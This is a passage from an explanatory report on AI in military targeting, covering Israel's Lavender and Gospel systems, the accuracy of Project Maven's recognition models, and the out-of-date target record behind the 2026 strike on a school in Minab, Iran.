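Both accounts of human review could be true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Records of when an analyst opened each file, what they read and when approval followed would largely resolve the dispute. An analyst who had been sceptical of the first reports on the Gospel wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. He thought the evidence pointed to speed taking priority over accuracy, but that outsiders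 could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

### New testimony and analysis in 2026

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff. *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (News, 2026) reports that some of the interviewees again described AI systems that identified large numbers of suspected low-ranking Hamas members, whom the military bombed at home at night.

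They also said that officers hacked targets' phones and listened to their conversations with their families, sometimes until shortly before an attack. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) adds that "Where's Daddy?" used children's words to confirm that their father was home. Listening could catch some errors caused when a phone changes hands, but the testimony does not establish how often officers listened.

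The film is weaker confirmation than 24 interviewees might seem to provide. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the interviewees discuss different subjects, that the film offers no independent verification and that its makers did not ask the military to respond. Abraham also conducted the earlier interviews, and some people may have spoken to him both times. The film adds testimony to the public record, but no documents or test results that could be used to check the 90% figure.

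Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak went further in a June 2026 paper, arguing that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. They discuss this argument in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Rehak cites the earlier journalism for the data behind the scores, so the paper is a new analysis of mostly existing evidence.

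Ben Daniel argues that the speed and number of attacks, each of which officers could justify on its own, did more harm than machine error. Arithmetic supports part of his argument, since a better classifier would hardly reduce civilian deaths under a policy of bombing people at home with their families. An officer gave Abraham the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If a strike kills everyone inside, 91% of the dead are civilians even when all of Lavender's identifications are correct. If 10% of the identifications are wrong, the civilian share rises to 92%.

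His claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI is harder to establish. The military said it struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, half of them power targets. It reportedly had not yet approved automatic use of Lavender's lists, though the Gospel may have contributed to these early attacks.

Little is publicly known about successors to either system. The German outlet Netzpolitik, introducing its interview with Woodcock and Rehak, describes Lavender as searching for targets in Lebanon as well as Gaza, but doesn't explain how it was trained there. The 90% precision figure from Gaza cannot be assumed to apply in Lebanon, where the armed groups and phone networks are different.

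## Recognition models in Maven and in Ukraine

Recognition models identify objects by their appearance. Their mistakes are easier to check than those of Lavender, which scored people by their habits, because an analyst can compare a suspected tank with a sharper photograph. The best-documented recognition models belong to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Much of the public information about their performance comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026.

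The armed forces were collecting far more video than people could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives an example from Maxar, a commercial satellite company, whose technology chief estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

### How Maven's first models learned

To build a recognition model, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and label each one, as a truck or a person, for example. A training program then adjusts the model until its boxes and labels match theirs. Given a new image, the model produces labelled boxes, each with a score, and the software displays those that score above a threshold. The model can use anything that separates the labelled objects from their surroundings. If every truck in the training images stands on pale sand, the model may rely partly on the contrast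 between a dark shape and pale ground.

A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Maven had several years of old drone footage but could not make it work with current systems. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who worked inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, though not always. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the project, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

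Maven's first algorithms went into use in Somalia in 2017. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that they examined each frame of video separately and might recognise a man in one frame but not the next, so the boxes marking detections flickered on and off. The algorithms also labelled clouds as school buses. The operators soon stopped using them, and resumed only after a specialist joined them to adjust the display. During a later raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen.

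Reports of Maven's early accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report of about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The figures may differ because the model was used in different places, or because they measure different things. For example, if a video shows ten vehicles and the model finds eight of them but also marks nine rocks as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but more than half of its detections (nine of 17) are wrong.

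### Maven Smart System in 2026

Users see the output of these models on a platform called Maven Smart System. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built it after Google left the project over employee protests. Other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, supplied recognition models. An accuracy figure therefore applies to one model on one kind of image, not to the whole platform.

The platform shows data from many sources on one map, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. Image models search the satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, blue boxes show friendly forces and no-strike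 zones.

A user can check a label, select the target and compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software ranks these options. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

Maven has also used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models don't find targets in images themselves but speed up the steps that follow. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections from image models for patterns over time. If many of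 those detections are false, the language model will be searching for patterns in errors, and a fluent summary may not show which detections were doubtful.

The Pentagon has ordered its contractors to remove Claude from their military products after Anthropic refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. If Palantir replaces Claude with one of their models, test results for Claude will not show how well the new model summarises or ranks the same detections.

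Users still make the final decision to strike. When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers described six points in the targeting process where people were involved. Computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may be true of the last step even if people exercise little judgement in the earlier ones. One officer described a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." when agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions.

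### What the published accuracy figures mean

The table lists the main public figures. They come from different models and tests, so they do not form a trend.

| Conditions | Period | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Middle East | 2017 | About 80% accuracy |
| Early operations, including Somalia | From 2017 | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | Not given | 70% success |
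| Philippines, with models from the desert | Not given | 30% accuracy or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 2022 | Detection scores of 10–30% |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | 2022 or later | Ten false detections per square kilometre |
| Overall | Reported in 2024 | About 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Reported in 2024 | Below 30% accuracy |

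The 60% and 84% figures are the most quoted. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gave them in the present tense in March 2026, but the Air Force Times text credits them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they describe models from 2024 or earlier. No newer overall figure appears to be public. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no recognition score. The figures for Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine come from Manson's book and interviews, and became public in 2026 but describe older models.

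It isn't clear whether the 60% is the share of real objects that the model found or the share of its labels that were right. Only the second would show how often the model marks the wrong thing, such as a truck, which could endanger people nearby. It also isn't clear whether the human analysts saw the same images. Manson reports that for a long time Maven's staff had no human baseline, so they struggled to say whether an algorithm was better or worse than a person.

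They also argued that such a comparison was unfair, because software can search areas that no staff could cover. This is a good argument when the task is finding objects. If analysts find 84% of the tanks in the images they examine but have time for only one image in ten, they find 8.4% of all the tanks. A model that finds 60% and examines every image finds far more. A model can also be quicker. In one case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike, and Maven detected him in under a second when the team later ran it on the same video.

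Searching a large area also produces many false detections. Suppose there is one military vehicle per square kilometre, the model finds 60% of them, and it makes the reported ten false detections per square kilometre. Its precision is

0.6 / (0.6 + 10) ≈ 5.7%

Over 1,000 square kilometres, analysts would have to reject 10,000 false detections to confirm 600 real vehicles. At ten seconds per detection, that would take one person about 29 hours. The vehicle density is invented, but the example shows how a model that saves time on searching can create a lot of checking.

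### The Air Force test disclosed in 2021

A US Air Force test suggests that a model's own scores may not warn users when conditions have changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

The experimental program performed well in its first trial, in which it had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set of data, but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

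The 25% is Simpson's rough figure for the model's measured accuracy, while the 90% is the model's confidence, and there is no evidence that it was ever that accurate. Simpson did not give the number of images or the accuracy under the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. The 25% came from a test, although Air Force Times describes it as a result "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the problem.

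If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, a user should expect ten to be wrong, but at 25% accuracy, 75 are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold would not help much if the wrong answers also have high scores. This can happen because many classifiers divide 100% among the categories they know, even when an image fits none of them. If an unfamiliar image looks slightly more like a missile than like anything else the model knows, most of the 100% may go to "missile".

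Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on recognition models. More images from other angles would probably help, but it is much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle than to photograph pedestrians for a driverless car. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones, though testing whether this works would still require real images.

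### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The claim that Maven let 20 people do the work of 2,000 is based on different evidence from the recognition figures. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the earliest detailed account. Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched a development exercise. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had been developing the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops went through every step from finding a target to firing live rounds at practice targets.

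Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison concerns staff numbers and output. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The paper gives no error rate for either cell, and two teams of the same size and output could differ greatly in how many targets they identified correctly. The corps was also taking part in an exercise, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a war.

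Later accounts have sometimes changed the claim. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco as saying that the corps cut the time needed to "accurately target" by a factor of 100. Her paper compares staff numbers (2,000 versus 20, a 100-fold difference) and does not measure how accurate the identifications were.

Army leaders hoped to use the platform to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally and each decision needed only one person, each would have 72 seconds per decision. By 2026, the system could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from around 1,000 without them (GZERO Media, 2026). The actual pace in Iran was lower. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If 2% of identifications are wrong, processing 5,000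 targets a day instead of 1,000 raises the number of daily errors from 20 to 100. Keeping it at 20 would require an error rate of 0.4%.

### Ukraine's snow, wrecks and camouflage

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was Maven's hardest test up to then. The 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian targets for Ukraine, but the models from earlier wars could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks. Because they could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, they were useless for assessing damage, and a commander relying on them might waste a missile on a wreck.

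The team bought time on more satellites and collected images of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. It asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better algorithms, and they retrained some overnight. Detection scores that had fallen to 10–30% began to recover, although The Wire China quotes Manson as saying that this took time. By May the corps was often passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a term chosen so that the United States would not appear to be selecting targets. Another measure of output is the number of points it shared, which was 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

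The project also reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. When the best are picked from so many, their test scores can overstate their accuracy. Suppose all 1,500 are equally good and each recognises half of all tanks. In a test on 100 images of tanks, about 26 of them would score 61 or more by luck. On 100 new images, the same 26 would average about 50. A fair estimate of their accuracy needs a second set of images that was not used to choose them.

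A column of tanks on an open road is also about the easiest target in a war. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company, Aero Center, that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front, said in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His figure is a developer's estimate from experience, and the task is different from finding tanks in satellite images. But the figure describes a later stage of the war, when both armies had had four years to learn how to hide.

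Camouflage makes retraining harder because people can label only the vehicles they recognise. If a labeller overlooks a tank under a net, the image goes into the training data as empty ground, and the model learns to treat such nets as background. The test images have the same labelling errors, so the test score leaves out the hidden tanks. If analysts can see only 40 of 100 tanks, a model that finds 36 of those 40 and none of the hidden ones scores 90% in the test, but its true detection rate is 36%. To correct the labels, analysts need evidence from outside the image, such as a heat-sensor reading, an intercepted message or a later picture of the tank driving out.

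Changes in tactics can also affect how much a drone relies on a recognition model. Electronic jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. A recognition model on the drone lets it find its target without the link, but then no operator can correct its mistakes. Many crews in Ukraine instead connect the drone to its operator with a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone. To protect civilians, Matviyuk's company and every other Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone interviewed keep the final decision with an operator.

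### What frequent retraining repairs

Overnight retraining was an emergency measure. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, and a separate company tested the models throughout. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Others switched algorithms off when they saw the accuracy drop. Probasco calls this justified scepticism, and it is a safeguard, but only against errors that users can see. They can easily spot a false box on a bare field, but when the model misses a tank, no box appears on the screen to alert them.

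The release schedule also delays the response to new camouflage. If a unit receives a new model every 90 days and the enemy is equally likely to change its camouflage on any day, the unit will wait an average of 45 days for the next release, even if developers get usable images immediately.

Retraining works well when the inputs have changed and people can label the new ones, as with snow, a new type of vehicle or a tank without its turret. It helps less with concept drift. For example, if soldiers start driving the same pickup trucks as farmers, a better picture of the truck won't show who is inside.

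Developers also need to check that a retrained model can still do what it did before. A model retrained mainly on images of snow may get worse in the desert, so they should test each new version on images of both. The new test images should be later than the training images, as in any back-test, and should come from different roads.

### Moving a model to another war

A model retrained many times in Ukraine still has an untested error rate in Iran. Some conditions there may favour it, since Iran's fixed military sites are far less concealed than most positions on the Ukrainian front, and the dry terrain may resemble Maven's early training images. But the equipment is different, and so are the civilian buildings and vehicles that a model might mistake for military ones. Central Command has published counts of targets struck in Iran, but no recognition scores for the war appear to be public.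 Even a high score would not rule out errors from out-of-date target records, which reportedly caused the strike on a school in Minab.

An initial test of a model in a new country needs far fewer images than training does. If testers label 300 tanks in local images and the model finds 90 of them, its detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 35%, provided the images are a fair sample. That is precise enough to show that a model which detected 70% of tanks elsewhere has failed in the new country. To measure false alarms, the testers would also need images of local lorries, farm machinery and buildings.

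To prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, American forces began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships and train models on them. They found that the hard drives on the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission, and had to persuade the Navy to keep the data. The models eventually recognised a Chinese destroyer in a video demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and that a splash of seawater can interrupt the tracking of a ship on a drone boat with one camera.

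Collecting the images before a war is much better than starting after the first failures, but peacetime images show ships whose crews have less reason to disguise them. Officials have told Manson that the United States would accept more risk from algorithms at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. That reasoning depends on merchant ships and fishing boats having left the area. If they haven't, the most serious error is labelling a civilian vessel as a warship, and a demonstration on a destroyer does not measure how often that happens.

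## The out-of-date target record behind the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An out-of-date record in the American target database described the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's armed forces.

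The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so public accounts rely on anonymous officials and satellite images. The most detailed is Bloomberg's, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials who took part in the investigation told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from a series of small failures rather than one disastrous decision. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

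### The site from 2013 to 2026

The table combines Bloomberg's account with satellite images that CNN described in July. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports CNN's findings for 2013 and 2016. The December 2025 finding comes from *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the CNN report by China's state news agency.

| Date | Event |
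|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the IRGC base share one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | The dividing walls and entrances appear complete |
| 2018 | The school has brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes at the site |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several times, but nobody updates the target database |
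| December 2025 | People appear to be playing in the schoolyard |
| Late February 2026 | The site becomes a recommended target for the first day of the war |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school |

The school also had a public website and murals visible from space, according to *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report in the Los Angeles Times.

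The record may never have been right about this building. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* describes a Drop Site News investigation, which found that the school had operated publicly for more than a decade. If so, children were probably studying there before the fence went up, when the building was still inside a military compound. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the targeting data apparently did not distinguish between the school and the base. The analysts who first listed the site may therefore have described the compound correctly but never recorded what each building was for.

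The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the error. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. By then the walls, the pitch and the play markings were all in place. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says these images did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures from 2018. The military's images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or nobody may have examined them for signs of civilian use. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, but that figure may refer to the written assessments rather than the photographs.

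### The number of people killed

Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Other reports gave higher totals, with at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) in March, about 180 in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) in May, and nearly 200 in a Bloomberg article in June.

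*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers died. But an article in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, gives 168 as the total number of deaths, about 120 of them pupils. Somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children. If so, the Iranian count would be close to Amnesty's, but this would not explain the totals of 175 and above.

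An AP reconstruction, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July, found that no complete list of the dead was available and treated the number of munitions that hit the school as unknown. The officials who later spoke to Bloomberg said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it.

### The analyst's note and the target database

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 was examining possible future targets in Iran. The analyst entered remarks in a digital intelligence tool not linked to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which also printed Bloomberg's reporting. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Nobody passed the information to military commanders.

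The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and is run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still describes it as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. An analyst with access to MIDB could therefore have removed the site as a target and recorded it as a protected place in the same system.

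Five years before the war, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that people had to update many MIDB records by hand, that the database could not use machine learning, and that it could not store everything the armed forces needed. Hundreds of other military systems were connected to it, so an uncorrected error could spread widely.

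GAO also distinguishes "producers", such as the DIA and the regional commands, which create the authoritative entries, from "contributors", such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supply the source material. An analyst at a contributing agency can notice that a building has changed but must rely on someone elsewhere to correct its record. Bloomberg's sources did not identify the analyst's agency, but said that at least two systems in which analysts comment on imagery had historically not been connected to the official database.

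In 2018, the DIA began developing the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. Its designers wanted it to take in new data automatically, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, such as a school's website. The first part, released in May 2020, covers infrastructure. While MARS was under development, the DIA planned only limited improvements to MIDB.

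The chief of the MARS programme expected the system to be fully operational in early 2026, after which the DIA would retire MIDB, according to *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* in Defense Daily. In June, Bloomberg reported that the transition was years behind schedule. Both systems were in use, but MIDB remained the authoritative source for targeting.

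Finishing MARS on time might not have prevented the strike. CNN's sources said both databases contained warnings to update information about Iranian targets before using it. A newer database could have made the school's website easier to find, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

The Pentagon already knew that target data could be badly out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of its records for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, intelligence agencies began updating the records of several thousand targets there with new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical ones took more than a year.

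### Warnings and the rush to prepare targets

The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack on Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, which, according to The New Indian Express, left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets, and that analysts updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats first and did not recheck many fixed sites, including Minab. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in the databases about old information. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the school strike.

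Updating mobile targets first makes sense if the aim is to protect American forces, because a missile launcher may have moved since yesterday, while a barracks will probably still be there next year. But this order ignores how many civilians an error could kill, and a wrong record for a building in a town is especially dangerous. Minab was also treated inconsistently, because IRGC naval sites were a high priority for Central Command and planners recommended striking the school site on the first day, but its record was not a high enough priority to be checked again.

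Central Command had the option of target vetting, a check of what a place is used for. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command did review targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used this formal process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

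The Minab target still had to pass several other reviews, which usually involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military reportedly stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing an error and worked from separate evidence, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. But extra reviewers hardly reduce the risk when they all rely on the same record and nothing in it suggests a problem.

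### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon once had staff whose job included looking at this kind of evidence. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration expanded the Pentagon's work on preventing civilian harm. A new strategy in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, Allam (2026) reports in the ProPublica article *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*.

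About 200 people had worked on the programme, roughly 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut around 90% of the staff. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts.

No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that the cuts were one reason, and that leaders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. The team's review had become routine in recent years, though it was not mandatory.

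Current and former officials told ProPublica that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Their judgement covered many operations, and Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether a review under those policies would have raised questions about Minab. Even a full team would have had little time. If ten people had divided 1,000 targets among them and spent an hour on each, the work would have taken ten ten-hour days. They would have had to choose which targets to examine, though someone looking for civilians could have quickly noticed a walled-off building with a football pitch.

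### Maven's part in the strike

Staff entered the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. It emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day of the attack on Iran. Before earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims. This time, according to people involved in the investigation, they did much of that work in several minutes with Maven.

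Staff could have spent the saved hours checking old records. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff instead relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. The reason is unclear, but Maven combines many sources on one screen, and users may have assumed that it also compared them.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases already displayed warnings on old records, staff should not have needed Maven to find those records. The two accounts may describe different people, since a planner using Maven might never have seen a warning that a commander had dismissed elsewhere. Publishing the target's complete electronic history, including what each screen showed and who opened it, could resolve the discrepancy.

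No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself, as Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* and The New Indian Express both note. Earlier press reports cited by The Decoder said the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but they do not establish whether Claude helped rank the Minab site. NDTV overstates the evidence in saying that overreliance on AI "was behind" the strike, because the officials named it as one of several causes.

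Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand what the software does differently from what the contract says. Palantir may therefore have met its contract while officers depended on a check that the software did not provide.

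Others blame people. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a human error that is common in wartime and sometimes devastating. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

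Human error is the best-supported explanation for why the record went uncorrected, because people could have fixed it at any time after 2019. AI matters more to what happened next, because software that helps staff assemble a large target list in minutes also increases the number of old records that someone has to check before the attack. It is unknown whether planners could have prepared as many targets without Maven.

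After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many bad records they miss or how many good ones they wrongly flag. Their results would also depend on which sources they can search. A search of MIDB alone would not have found the analyst's note, but a comparison with public maps or the school's website might have exposed the problem. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June.

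### How many old records are wrong

The risk from old records can be estimated from how often buildings change use. If a share *r* of listed sites changes use each year, and nobody has checked the records for *t* years, then

share of records that are wrong = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

This assumes that every record was right at its last check and that no site changes back. The real rate is not public, so the table uses an invented rate of 1% a year.

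| Years since the last check | Wrong records per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 7 | 68 |
| 10 | 96 |

If 1% of accurate records go out of date each year, about 68 of 1,000 would be wrong after seven years. The number would be 14 at 0.2% a year and 192 at 3%. Not every wrong record would lead to an attack on civilians, because a former barracks might now be a military warehouse or stand empty. If one in ten of the 68 changed sites now holds a school, a clinic or homes, the 1,000 records include about seven such places.

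For any one of these records, there is a 93% chance that the site's use has not changed, which may seem good enough to a commander reviewing a single target. The risk is much easier to see across the whole list, because a commander who approves all 1,000 targets can expect dozens of errors.

An expiry rule would forbid an attack on a fixed site unless someone had checked it within a set period, such as the past 12 months. If analysts spread accurate checks evenly over the year, the average record would be six months old and about five in 1,000 would be wrong at any time. At two hours per site, checking all 1,000 would take 2,000 hours. Twenty analysts working ten-hour days would need ten days to do this just before a war. In peacetime, they could cover all the sites in a year by checking about four each working day.

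The expiry rule would catch records that had gone unchecked for seven years. It would not catch a record that became wrong last week, when a family moved into an empty barracks, or one that had misidentified a school from the start. It could also fail if a quick review counted as a check. After 2019, people reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the database. If each review had reset the expiry date, the record could have looked current on the day of the strike. For the rule to work, reviewers would have to state what the building was used for and support that with a new image or another recent source.

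Commanders could also override the rule. CNN's account suggests that they already had a weaker version, a warning that information needed updating, and went ahead anyway. A rule that removed expired sites from the strike list until someone checked them would be harder to ignore, but it could block an urgent strike on a real missile depot. The military could allow exceptions and require the commander to record the reason for each one.

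Automated checks could reduce the work. Suppose software finds 80% of the 68 wrong records and mistakenly flags 5% of the 932 correct ones. It flags about 101 records, 54 of them wrong, so analysts can examine 101 sites instead of 1,000. About 14 wrong records go unflagged, and staff who assume the software has found every error would have little reason to look for them.

### The duty to verify and the UN findings

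Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Although the United States and Iran have signed but not ratified the protocol, the ICRC considers this duty part of customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the treaty.

"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, so the law does not demand certainty. A crew under fire can do less than staff planning an attack on a fixed building. The building in Minab had stood for years, and commercial satellite images of it were available. It is hard to argue that nobody could have looked at it recently, although staff had more than 1,000 other targets to assess.

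In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times. The war crime finding also covered a second strike on the same day as the school strike, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd and killed 22 people.

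The mission determined that the school was "the intended point of impact", so it did not regard the damage as a side effect of the attack on the base. The newspaper Kayhan quotes the mission as finding no evidence of military use, and as saying that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

Recklessness is a more serious charge than negligence because it requires that a commander knew of the danger and went ahead, not just that the commander should have known. The database warnings that CNN reported are therefore important evidence if commanders saw them. But a commander could know that a record was old without knowing that a particular building might be a school, and the public evidence does not show what each commander knew about Minab. The mission's report isn't binding, and its "reasonable grounds" standard is lower than the standard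 of proof for a criminal conviction.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. An administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians", which may be true of the planners' intentions but does not address the charge that they failed to verify the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. An active base next door would not make the school itself a lawful target. Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and said that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible.

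### The unpublished investigation

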